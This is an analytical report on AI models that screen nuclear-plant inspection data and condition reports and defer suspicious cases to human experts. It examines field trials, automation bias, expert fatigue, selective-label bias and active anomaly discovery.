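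Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people who have given the same answer many times begin to doubt it, like students who see a row of identical answers in a multiple-choice exam. They found that, in the lopsided groups, a change of answer was more often wrong after a long run of identical answers. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a long run usually consists of the common answer. The change that ends it is therefore usually to the rare answer, which is wrong more often because few galaxies of that type are present. The finding fits equally well with an effect described by Caruso and colleagues, in which people who get no feedback may widen a category when its members become rare.

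For an inspector, the same behaviour would mean more false alarms on harmless records, which are much less serious than missed flaws. But the participants had no reason to expect a lopsided mix, whereas inspectors know that flaws are rare. The mammographers' results seem the better guide because they come from professionals doing their own work. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling users that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but their experiment did not test this.

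### Countering the effect of rarity

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one remedy raised detection of rare targets: inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also increased false alarms, but those are acceptable in an inspection. In the example above, moving the expert back to the tested criterion adds about 28 false alarms and catches nearly four more failures.

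A plant could imitate the bursts by giving analysts a short session before each shift in which half the records contain a virtual flaw and analysts learn the answer immediately. Scattering a few test cases through the real work looks less promising, because *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

Incentives may help as well. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets. False feedback, which tells people they have missed targets when they haven't, also reduces the effect. A plant could hardly give its analysts false feedback, but it could truthfully tell them which virtual flaws they had missed.

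### What the expert is told about the model

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when the advice is wrong. The experiments below tested for it with wildlife photographs and hospital patients, and the results may differ for industrial inspection.

Bondi and colleagues showed each participant 20 deferred images under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. Participants were most accurate, at 61.9%, when told only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when given no message. The researchers think people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image.

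Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. When the prediction was wrong and came without a deferral notice, participants were right only 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Participants already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so seeing them could help less. Two experts who work with the Serengeti images also took the survey. Both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, but two people are far too few to support a conclusion about experts.

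In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to each read descriptions of nine hospital patients and choose treatments. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. The clinicians worked without AI on the first three cases. For the other six, one group saw a model's predictions for all three causes. The other group saw the same predictions, except that the system hid every wrong one and a few correct ones, and notified the clinician that it was deferring to them.

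The results below are for the predictions that the system selected for hiding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, deferral announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the AI's wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 12 points, an example of automation bias in professionals. Hiding those predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed needed treatments more often than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all had confirmed that it did not mean this.

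Part of the increase may be due to the order of the cases. Those without AI always came first, and a clinician who hurried through the later ones and selected fewer treatments would produce the same pattern. Even so, the study is a serious warning against estimating a joint system's performance from decisions that experts made on their own.

The two studies reached different results on whether telling experts that the model has deferred helps, perhaps because their tasks differ. Each wildlife image came with one question, which the model either answered or deferred. The clinicians had three questions per patient and could see some of the model's answers, which may have drawn their attention away from the questions it had deferred. Inspection is more like the wildlife task when each record needs a single yes-or-no decision, and more like the hospital task when the display names some flaw types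 and leaves others undecided.

Practice with the system may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used similar tools before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher under deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

Work by Hemmer and colleagues from 2023 is more favourable to deferral. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports their finding that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Pesenti and colleagues add that participants felt more capable with deferred items than with randomly chosen ones. These results are encouraging for systems that send people the cases they are good at, but the benefit may not carry over to a screen for rare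 failures, which sends them whatever looks suspicious.

Bondi and colleagues' results suggest hiding the model's prediction, but in a one-sided screen the handover itself reveals it. The operator could weaken that signal by mixing the 1,000 randomly chosen audit records from the previous section into the 3,000 handed-over ones without marking which is which. The expert would then have to judge each record on its merits. There would be more records to read, and a slightly smaller share of them would be failures, about 0.5% instead of 0.6%.

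### Does less reading keep the expert alert?

Developers of inspection software argue the opposite, that screening improves the expert's judgment by removing most of the tedium. If reading time shrinks in proportion to the amount of data, reading the records for a reactor head takes about three or four hours instead of several days, although suspicious records will take longer than average.

Some research on attention supports the argument. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, people should miss fewer targets when the task is less monotonous. But a screen shortens the expert's task without necessarily making it less monotonous, since more than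 99% of the records that reach the expert are still harmless.

Direct measurements of fatigue come mainly from radiology. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists, whose false-alarm rate was about 17% in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. It also cites Vosshenrich and colleagues, who found that trainee radiologists' performance declined over each working day and partly recovered after a midday break. These findings are a good reason to schedule breaks and limit shifts, but they don't establish that a screen prevents the decline, because neither study compared reading with and without one. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read less and found more cancers, but the software also marked suspicious areas for them, so reduced fatigue may not have contributed to the increase.

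A plant could test the claim by hiding virtual flaws early and late in shifts, with and without the screen. It would need about 435 early flaws and 435 late ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% over a shift. If the flaws were copies of a few cracks, they would provide only as much information as a far smaller number of distinct flaws.

### Deferral rules that follow a changing expert

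Two methods from 2026 let the deferral rule respond to the expert's condition. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then declines with the number of cases handed over, $\rho$. In a session of $L$ cases, accuracy during the decline is

$$w(\rho)=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{w_{\text{peak}}-w_{\text{base}}}{1+e^{k(\rho-\bar\rho L)}}$$

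where $k$ sets how steep the decline is and $\bar\rho$ sets when it is halfway complete. In one of their examples, accuracy peaks at 100% and sinks towards 70%. It reaches 85% once the expert has judged 37.5% of the session's cases.

Handing over a case now therefore makes the expert less accurate later. A rule that considers each case separately ignores this effect, so Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a policy for the whole session, within limits on how many cases the expert receives. The policy outperformed earlier methods at the same deferral rate on four image datasets. However, all the experts were simulated. Their errors were random regardless of how hard the case was, and their accuracy never recovered during a session.

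Mou and colleagues train a network on sequences of cases and expert answers, without assuming a particular curve. They also give the network a record of whether the expert's last checked answer was right. In a test on small photographs, they simulated experts using the accuracy records of three real annotators. Accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time. When they replayed 200 actual answers from each annotator, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. The annotators had given these answers without the system, so they could not react to it.

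For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist from published fatigue data and exaggerated the decline from fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. The simulated gains are therefore a poor guide to how much a hospital would gain. Mou and colleagues state that the method needs validation with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

In the photograph experiments, withholding all feedback about the expert lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. The network had mostly learned when in the session each expert tended to get worse. A plant whose experts show a similar pattern could get much of the benefit from a sensible rota.

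Feedback would also mislead in inspection, because an expert who dismissed all 3,000 records without looking would be right on 99.4% of them. The system should track misses on seeded flaws instead.

When the expert is tired, these methods let the model decide, which in a one-sided screen means clearing more suspicious records. The earlier cost calculation gives little support for this, since expert error hardly changes the threshold for clearing a record. Ultrasonic recordings can wait, so it makes more sense to keep the record for a rested expert.

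### Losing touch with ordinary records

An analyst who used to read all 100,000 records now reads 3,000. The number of failures the analyst sees falls only from 20 to 19, so almost all the records no longer read are harmless. New analysts may never gain experience with such records. This matters if the plant has to withdraw the model and go back to having analysts read every record, and it may also make analysts worse at judging the cases they still see.

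Research on luggage screening suggests that familiarity with harmless items helps people find threats. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, researchers taught novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, without training them on threats. The novices could then search effectively for threats in simulated luggage. This familiarity should be particularly useful for spotting a flaw that nobody has seen before. But the experiments tested novices gaining the skill, so they do not show how quickly experienced inspectors would lose it.

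The obvious countermeasure is for analysts to practice regularly on complete data. Reading one penetration per reactor head in full, without the model's marks, would add roughly half to the three or four hours of work that remain after screening. It would also serve as an audit of cleared records. If the engineer hid virtual flaws in the data, a rise in the analyst's miss rate from year to year would give some warning that unaided skill was fading.

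## What have trials at nuclear plants shown?

EPRI and Trueflaw, a Finnish company, first field-tested their AI model for screening ultrasonic data from reactor heads in early 2022, and it was used in a qualified inspection in Sweden in June 2025. In every trial at a plant, the model greatly reduced the data analysts had to read, sparing them most of it. It is much harder to tell how many flaws the model would miss. Neither EPRI's 2022 brief nor its 2025 journal article gives the number of flaws involved, and EPRI published most of the results on a model it helped build.

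### Real axial flaws and virtual circumferential ones

The engineers trained the model on recordings from retired vessels, scans of new heads that had not yet entered service, and mock-ups with known flaws. They added virtual flaws to get enough examples. The model had to recognise two signs of a crack: an arc-shaped echo from the crack's tip, and a break in the lateral wave, the sound that travels along the surface from transmitter to receiver. Such a break usually means a crack on the inside of the tube.

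All the real flaws in the training data were axial, running along the tube. The circumferential flaws, which run around the tube and in the worst case can sever it, were all virtual. The copying method described earlier starts from a recorded signal, so the engineers must have altered axial signals or taken others from elsewhere. EPRI does not explain which. A model trained this way may detect real circumferential cracks well, but confirming that would require testing it on real ones.

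### EPRI's results up to 2022

| Data | Share flagged | Result | What EPRI compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant where earlier inspections missed flaws | 13% | All flawed regions flagged | Flaws known in hindsight |
| New reactor head, 65 penetrations | Under 1% | No flaws to find | – |
| Field trial, previous inspection | 5%, then 2% after retraining | Old repaired locations flagged | The plant's knowledge of its repairs |
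| Field trial, current inspection, 78 penetrations | 2% | Same findings as the human analysts | A full reading by the inspection company |
| Mock qualification | 13% to 59% | All flawed regions flagged | Known flaws in test specimens |

The trial in the first row is the most valuable because it tested the model on flaws that humans had missed, which comparisons with human findings usually leave out. Inspectors at an American plant had overlooked or misread axial flaws in several successive inspections. When EPRI ran the model on the recordings from those inspections, the model flagged every flawed region each time.

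The recordings may still contain few separate flaws, because the same ones appear in inspection after inspection. Somebody also eventually noticed these flaws, so they may be easier to detect than those that nobody has found.

EPRI attributes the high flag rate to the plant's inspection setup, which was rare in the training data. Flagging too much is the safer way for a model to go wrong on unfamiliar data, since extra flags only add reading time. But unfamiliar data can also make a model miss flaws, as happened in the Oak Ridge experiments described earlier when the researchers changed how they prepared the images.

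The mock qualification used more than five times the data that a real one requires. Its flaws included circumferential and off-axis cracks, so its results are the best early evidence that the virtual circumferential flaws were effective. EPRI attributes the flag rate of up to 59% to the density of flaws in the specimens. That is reasonable, and the perfect score is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few flaws. A tool that marked 59% of the regions at random would catch ten flaws out of ten only about once in 200 attempts. EPRI does not report how much of the sound material the model flagged, which is needed to judge its selectivity.

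### Retraining during the field trial

In early 2022, EPRI analysts and the contractor that supplied the model ran a shadow trial alongside a regular inspection at an American plant. The plant's inspection company read all the data as usual, and the two teams communicated only as the utility's staff directed.

Before the new inspection began, the team ran the model on recordings from the previous one. It flagged about 5% of the data, and the review took four hours. Judging from an analyst's experience, reading everything would have taken nearly three days, though nobody timed this.

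One harmless condition at the ends of the tubes kept triggering flags. The team retrained the model on site with three of the old files, checked it against benchmark data to make sure it still detected flaws as well as before, and ran it again. The share of flagged data fell to 2%.

The retrained model then screened the 78 penetrations as new data arrived, and again flagged about 2% of the data. Analysts therefore had 463 feet of data to read instead of 4.4 miles. They spent about four minutes on each penetration, or a little over five hours in all, even though they recorded the reason for every flag. About 56% of the flags came from the weld interface or mechanical effects, which an inspector has to assess anyway. Only about 13% had no identifiable cause in the tube.

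This is convincing evidence about workload but weaker evidence about detection. All the relevant indications lay within the 463 feet, and the two teams reached the same results, but as in any shadow trial, the results could only be checked against what the human readers found. The trial may not have included any new cracks, since the only flaws EPRI describes are old ones at repaired locations.

Lowering the flag rate from 5% to 2% by retraining carries a risk, because the model now clears about 700 feet of data that it would previously have handed over. If a crack formed at the end of a tube, the retrained model might mistake it for the harmless condition. The benchmark check would reveal this only if the benchmark included such a crack. During the trial the inspection company read those 700 feet anyway, but in a one-sided screen nobody would read them. A plant also could not retrain a qualified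 model like this, because the approval covers only the version with frozen parameters.

EPRI's guide for utilities (2025) reports a second successful field trial in 2023 and gives an example in which the review took about four hours instead of four days. It also notes that a utility needs no qualification to use the model as a backup. The inspection company still reads everything, and the utility's staff use the model's flags to check the company's work. If the model misses a flaw, the plant loses only a second look at it. The utility could also collect evidence on the model at almost no risk, just by recording each flaw the inspection company found and whether the model had flagged it.

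### Ringhals, 2025

Vattenfall, the Swedish utility that runs the Ringhals plant, planned to have the model screen all the data before any analyst saw them, rather than use it only as a backup. Leif Esp, who worked on the project for EPRI, told EPRI Journal that this seemed "kind of an aggressive first step".

The method first had to pass an open test, on mock-ups that participants could study beforehand, and then a blind test. Ringhals had no mock-ups of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish qualification body approved them. In the blind test, the model had to flag every flaw before the analysts could see any data. It did so, and Esp said every analyst who then took the test passed.

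An outside body judged this test, so it is stronger evidence than EPRI's own mock qualification. But EPRI supplied the mock-ups and had helped train the model, so the test was fair only if none of the blind specimens were in the training data, and there is no sign that any were.

Requiring the model to find every flaw is a stricter test when there are more flaws, but EPRI Journal does not give the number.

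| Flaws in the test, all flagged | Detection rate shown at 95% confidence | Chance that a model with a 90% detection rate would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 29 | 90% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.2% |

If a qualification body published the number of flaws after a blind test, other plants could see which row of the table applies. The number would reveal little about the specimens, which the body has good reason to keep secret.

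The analysts' results are also hard to apply to real inspections. Mock-ups contain far more flaws than a reactor head in service, and research on rare targets suggests that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. The analysts could also look at all the data during the test, whereas EPRI's 2022 brief had proposed showing them only the flagged regions. Full access lets analysts compare a suspicious echo with its surroundings, and it is not a problem if they also have it at work. But the test does not show how well they would do with the flagged regions alone.

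The first qualified inspection took place on 3 June 2025, according to ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Wesdyne carried it out after the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the approval. At first, the analysts did not trust the model and read all the data themselves. EPRI Journal reports that within several days they were confident it was missing nothing. In the second outage, Vattenfall relied on the model from the start.

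The value of the analysts' recheck depended on whether the reactor head had flaws. If it had none, they would have found nothing in the cleared data, however poor the model was. If it had one and the model flagged it, the recheck showed only that the detection rate was at least 5%. Even flagging five flaws out of five would have shown only that the rate was at least 55%. The recheck did establish that the model had cleared nothing the analysts considered suspicious on that head. This is useful, but most of the agreement was about harmless records. The analysts may also have read the records less critically once they knew the model had cleared them.

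If analysts read only the flagged data in the second outage, nobody could have noticed a miss. EPRI Journal reports that the system was deployed at two of the plant's units, so the second outage may have involved a different reactor head from the one analysts had rechecked. Results from one head are weaker evidence about another, particularly if their welds or scan conditions differ.

### Three misses in an outside test

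Tests of another Trueflaw model, sponsored by the US nuclear regulator, do report misses. The model is for dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals, such as a pipe and a reactor nozzle. EPRI had reported good results for a model of this kind in 2022, but on open samples. Elen and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Oak Ridge, tested a commercial version on PNNL's mock-ups. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe, and a few were machined notches.

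The test favoured the model in one respect, because the researchers recorded the data with the same procedure used for its training data. They left out scans of cast stainless steel, for which no procedure applied. A senior ultrasonic inspector then checked every mark the model made against the known flaws.

The version that PNNL received in April 2025 detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies a total of 40. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 81% to 99%. It may be too narrow, because the researchers scanned the welds from both sides and two scans of the same crack are not independent.

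Elen and colleagues also report a "false call probability" of 44% but don't state what they divided by. Their precision figure, the share of the model's calls that were real flaws, is easier to interpret. By coincidence it is also 44%, so the model made nearly 50 false calls along with its 37 detections.

That count depends on the grading rules. When the model marked the same flaw several times, the researchers counted one detection and discarded the other marks. In one example, the model made six marks on a specimen with two flaws. Two counted as detections, three were repeats, and one had no size. An analyst would have had to look at all six. But the researchers also counted some very small marks as false calls, even though a few appeared to belong to a real flaw.

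A newer version found every flaw but raised more false calls. PNNL received it in June according to the slides, and in July according to a poster by Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. The result does not prove that the newer model is better at telling flaws from sound material, because lowering the old model's threshold could have had the same effect. The newer version also found only three more flaws, and if the two versions were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. And if Trueflaw knew which flaws the first version had missed, the second test was easier than the first.

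When an expert reviews what the model flags, finding three more cracks is probably worth the extra false calls. That depends on how many extra false calls there were, which Elen and colleagues do not report. They tested the model without analysts, so the results cover only the first way a joint system can miss a failure.

An outside laboratory found three misses in a product from the same company, which is a reason for caution. This doesn't contradict the perfect scores on reactor heads, because the welds and models are different. PNNL plans to evaluate reactor-head models, which Elen describes as close to being able to pass the American qualification tests. An outside test with a published number of flaws would provide more evidence about these models than another successful outage.

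### Condition reports that software sorts

Nuclear plants also use models to sort text. Staff write a condition report whenever they notice a problem, from a broken office chair to a leak, as Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes. A single plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*. An engineer has to check each one for a functional failure, meaning that safety-related equipment could not do its job.

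Nuclearn, a company in Phoenix, sells software for this work. Its chief executive, Bradley Fox, says in *Automating 50.59s with AI* that more than 65 reactors use its products. SJF Ventures, one of its investors, claims in *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* that in one case the software automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports with 99.95% accuracy, saving over 5,600 hours of engineering time. SJF Ventures does not name the plant or the period, define accuracy, or mention any check of the roughly 33,000 reports that the software handled.

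As with inspection records, accuracy means little without the number of failures. If 19 of the 38,000 reports described a failure, software that always answered "no failure" would also be 99.95% accurate.

EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), which Nuclearn wrote under contract, describes a model that developers built at one unnamed utility to screen reports for functional failures. The model could answer only "no" or "indeterminate". At first, engineers saw its answers as labels on the reports but still decided every case themselves, much as in a shadow trial. The developers estimated that the model could automate about 40% of the decisions.

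People still read some automated reports. For general screening, the same utility later let the software fill in the form and send the report straight to a management review. But a manager who receives a completed form has less reason to look for a failure than an engineer who has to make the decision.

The published shares vary widely. Besides the 40% and the 87%, Jensen Hughes claims a 60% reduction in manual review, and Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates the hours saved by assuming that about 50% of screening is automatic. These figures are a poor way to compare products because an operator can automate any share of the reports by moving the confidence threshold.

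EPRI sets that threshold by cost, using the same reasoning as Chow's rule. In its example, automating a report correctly saves \$100 and an error costs \$2,400, so the software should decide whenever its confidence is at least

$$\frac{2400}{2400+100}=96\%$$

This treats all errors alike. A report sent to the wrong department may well cost \$2,400, but if an overlooked functional failure cost \$1 million, the threshold would be 99.99%. The EPRI report warns that confidence values are almost always miscalibrated. It advises plants to start with very high thresholds, then automate more and check fewer reports by hand as they come to trust the system. Starting cautiously is sensible, but checking fewer reports is safe only if the earlier checks included enough failures to justify that trust. Ringhals had the same difficulty.

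Errors in automated reports usually come to light when someone later changes the record, for example after an audit. Nobody has an obvious reason to reopen a report that the software filed as harmless, so an accuracy figure based on later changes would be too high. Human decisions are also an imperfect standard. The EPRI report estimates, from anecdotal experience, that they are 95% to 99% accurate for most decisions. If people are wrong in at least one case in a hundred, the software's agreement with them could not establish that it is 99.95% accurate, unless they make far fewer mistakes on the easy reports that the software handles itself.

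*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Work Management and Inspection Automation* (Giraud, 2024), published by Idaho National Laboratory, directly compares people with a model on 1,945 reports. The task was to decide whether each report described a "condition adverse to quality", a problem that could affect safety or the plant's quality programme.

| | Model: adverse | Model: not adverse |
|---|---|---|
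| People: adverse | 478 | 199 |
| People: not adverse | 23 | 1,245 |

People and the model agreed on 89% of the reports. But of the 677 reports that people had called adverse, the model classified 199 (29%) as harmless. If a plant had used the model as a one-sided screen, it would have cleared those 199 reports.

That figure is probably not a fair estimate of the model's miss rate, which would be alarming if it were that high. The laboratory was using the model to examine how well a plant screens its reports, so people may have classified some of the disputed reports too cautiously. Giraud does not report whether the model or the people were right. A system that defers would also keep only the cases in which it was confident, and this comparison applied no confidence threshold.

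A plant with Nuclearn's software could estimate how often the software makes errors on its reports by having engineers read a random sample of the automated ones. To show an error rate of at most 0.05%, they would have to read about 6,000 reports without finding an error. The claimed savings imply about ten minutes per report, so this would take about 1,000 of the 5,600 hours saved. That seems practical, but even if the engineers found no errors, the 33,000 automated reports could still include about 15 overlooked functional failures.

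## What can the system learn from the experts' answers?

Each inspection in the running example gives the plant 3,000 expert answers worth learning from. In a feedback cycle, the model passes records to the expert, who judges them, and an engineer turns the judgments into labels. The engineer then retrains the model or moves the deferral threshold, and the new version determines which records the expert sees at the next inspection. Whether the plant may use that version depends on its approval, which the next section covers.

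The weakness of this cycle is that the model's own decisions determine which records get an answer. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

### Two failures labelled as normal

Suppose the engineer treats every cleared record as normal and every expert answer as true.

| Records | True state | Label | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Failure | Failure | Expert |
| 30 | Harmless | Failure | Expert |
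| 2,951 | Harmless | Normal | Expert |
| 1 | Failure | Normal | Expert |
| 96,999 | Harmless | Normal | Assumption |
| 1 | Failure | Normal | Assumption |

Investigating every reported failure exposes the 30 false alarms, which would otherwise make up most of the records labelled as failures. Nobody investigates the 99,952 records labelled as normal, so the system trains on two of the 20 failures as examples of sound metal. With the more cautious expert from the earlier calculation on rare targets, it would train on between five and six mislabelled failures.

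These two labels do different kinds of damage. Let $p$ be the model's failure probability for a record and $y$ its label, 1 for a failure and 0 for normal. Under the ordinary log loss, a training step moves the log-odds of the record's score in proportion to

$$y-p$$

Suppose the model assigned a probability of 50% to the failure that the expert dismissed. The correct label would push its score up by 0.5. The wrong label instead pushes it down by 0.5 and also lowers the scores of similar flaws. After a few cycles, such flaws may score too low to reach the expert. The cleared failure had a probability of perhaps 0.05%, so the wrong label barely changes its score. The harm in that case is that the model misses the upward push of almost 1 that the correct label would have given.

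Retraining therefore teaches the model to clear similar flaws again. If a group of 200 similar cleared records contains one failure, its true failure rate is 0.5%, nearly five times the rate at which a review becomes worthwhile, but its rate in the training data is zero because the failure was labeled as cleared.

Moving only the threshold is not safe either. Suppose the 18 confirmed failures all rank among the 1,200 highest-scoring records, and an engineer therefore has the expert read only those 1,200. A new failure from the same source has a 1 in 19 chance of scoring below all 18, so the change could lose about 5% of the failures that the expert now finds. If the engineer repeats this after every inspection, the threshold can only move toward handing over fewer records, because a cleared record never becomes a confirmed failure and so never gives a reason to hand over more.

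The same labels also distort comparisons between the old model and a new one. If the new model handed the experts the failure that the old one cleared, this correct decision would count as a false alarm and make the new model look worse.

### Getting better labels

The engineer could train only on the records that the expert examined. The model chose them by their appearance, so among examined records that look alike, the failure rate is accurate except for the expert's errors. But this training set leaves out 96,999 correctly labelled examples of normal variation, and the model has to extrapolate to records unlike any that the expert saw. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a paper on finding anomalies in company accounts, cites earlier work showing that a training set of deliberately selected points is not representative.

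The standard correction is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier for audits, but it makes training unstable when there are few failures. If one of 1,000 audited records contained a failure, its weight of 97 would be more than five times the combined weight of the 18 confirmed failures. An engineer can cap the weights, but then the model again learns too little about the records it clears.

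An engineer who wants examples rather than an unbiased estimate can pick a varied set of cleared records. Software could sort the 97,000 into 500 groups of similar records, and the expert could read two from each. If the cleared failure is in a group of 20 unusual records, the expert has a 10% chance of seeing it, compared with about 1% under random sampling. If it is in a group of average size, the chance is still about 1%.

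A second opinion can catch the expert's errors. Having another analyst read all 2,952 records that the first one dismissed would cost 2,952 units at the prices used earlier, and would save at most 1,000 by finding the missed failure. Reading only the 300 with the highest model scores would cost 300. If the second analyst catches 95% of such flaws, this is worth the cost when there is at least a 32% chance that the missed failure is among the 300. The second analyst may well catch fewer, since a flaw that one person dismissed is probably hard to recognize. For the same reason, agreement between the two analysts is weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the second knows the first one's answer.

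Physical evidence is better, but it usually isn't available for places where the inspection found nothing, because nobody repairs them. Repairs can expose the false alarms among the 48 reports. Retired parts are an exception, because engineers can cut them open at places that the model cleared and compare what they find with old recordings. Reviewing archived recordings, as described earlier, is cheaper. If a confirmed crack is visible in an old scan, the engineer can correct the scan's label and add the kind of example that the training data lacked, although the correction may come years late.

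### Confirm, override or label

Sandia National Laboratories, which makes ceramic components for American nuclear weapons, is introducing an inspection system that collects experts' answers during ordinary work. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the old procedure took up to an hour at a microscope for each part. The new system takes optical images of the surface and acoustic images of the interior, and a patch-based detector from the same family as PatchCore marks unusual areas.

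A web application shows operators the raw image next to the marked one and lists the most suspicious findings first. Operators can confirm or override a finding, or label the image, for instance as containing a crack. When neither the operator nor the software can identify a mark, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review. Sandia plans to use the labels in future training sets.

Sending unclear parts for further review is useful because it keeps guesses from becoming labels. But the sorted list creates its own selective-labels problem, because an inspector can reject a part on its top-ranked finding, and defects further down the list may then never get a label. Training an operator takes about a week instead of one to two years, which is a large practical gain, but new operators may give less reliable labels for defects they have never seen.

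Sandia aims to find more than 99% of defects, but Buntz reports no measured result. The process engineer leading the project estimates that manual visual inspection in industry finds around 80%. Some kinds of defect appear on one part in a thousand or fewer, so collecting the 299 examples needed to show a 99% detection rate for one of these kinds would take about 300,000 parts. For now, the team makes some of its rare defects by hand, sometimes by hitting a part with a hammer.

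### Reordering the queue after each answer

Active anomaly discovery uses each answer immediately, to decide which case the expert should see next. Das, Wong and colleagues, in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, introduced the method in 2016. They started from a detector that combines many simple measures of unusualness. If $z_i$ lists the values of these measures for record $i$ and $w$ holds their weights, the record's anomaly score is

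$$a_i=w\cdot z_i$$

The weights start out equal. The expert judges the highest-scoring record, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that known anomalies score above a cutoff near the top of the ranking and known harmless records score below it. A penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values, so a few answers can't drastically change a reasonable detector. The expert then judges the new highest-scoring record.

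Suppose there are only two measures, one for echoes near the end of a tube and one for breaks in the lateral wave.

| Record | Two measures | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | 10 and 2 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| B, harmless | 9 and 2 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| C, crack | 3 and 7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| D, crack near the tube end | 8 and 2.5 | 5.25 | 4.15 |

The expert sees A first and calls it harmless. If the algorithm responds by changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7, crack C moves to the top, and B falls without anyone having to look at it. But D's score drops about as much as B's, because D resembles the harmless records on the measure that now has less weight.

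Das and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets in which between 0.9% and 7% of cases were anomalies, with 60 or 100 queries. The method always found more anomalies than the same detector without feedback. The answers came from a simulated expert that was always right, so the results are optimistic. The method could also learn even if every answer so far was "harmless", which is useful at the start of a search for rare failures.

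*Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries* (Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the changing brightness of supernovae and similar objects. The base detector was an isolation forest, which gives a high score to objects that a few random splits of the data separate from the rest. Two human experts examined every candidate in the real data.

| Data | Candidates reviewed | Anomalies, random order | Anomalies, fixed ranking | Anomalies, with feedback |
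|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,223 simulated objects | 145 | 3 | 11 | 117 |
| 1,999 real objects | 40 | 2 | 6 | 11 |

Feedback raised the yield from 0.08 to 0.81 anomalies per query on the simulated data, and from 0.15 to about 0.28 on the real data. But one of the 11 anomalies found in the real data looked anomalous only because its catalogue entry contained wrong measurements.

### More anomalies, but of which kinds?

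The breakdown by type is less encouraging. The simulated data contained three types of anomaly.

| Type | In the data | Found by fixed ranking | Found with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-instability supernovae | 184 | 4 | 112 |
| Binary microlensing events | 45 | 7 | 5 |
| Supernovae similar to SN 1991bg | 47 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the gain from feedback came from the most common type. Feedback found slightly fewer microlensing events than the fixed ranking did, and neither method found any of the third type. On the real data, five of the 11 anomalies found with feedback were of one type. The 40 candidates selected with feedback omitted five of the six anomalies in the fixed ranking, including three unusually bright supernovae. These are small numbers from single comparisons, but an inspection needs to find every kind of failure, and a method with a high yield per query can still miss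 some kinds.

*Machine learning for journal entry testing* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has measured whether such feedback widens the range of anomaly types found or only finds more of the known ones. Varying the cases sent to experts is a partial remedy. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (2019) compared batches of three deliberately varied cases with batches of the three highest-scoring ones, and found about as many anomalies with either. If that holds for inspection data, a plant could vary the cases in its queue and still find about as many anomalies.

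Later work has made the method more practical but has not settled this question. *DQS* (2025) points out that a detector trained without labels has no natural way to use them, so the designer has to choose which cases to query and how the answers change the model. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) tried budgets of 30, 50 and 100 queries on sensor data. On one standard benchmark, feedback raised the scores within anomalous stretches and separated them better from the scores during normal operation.

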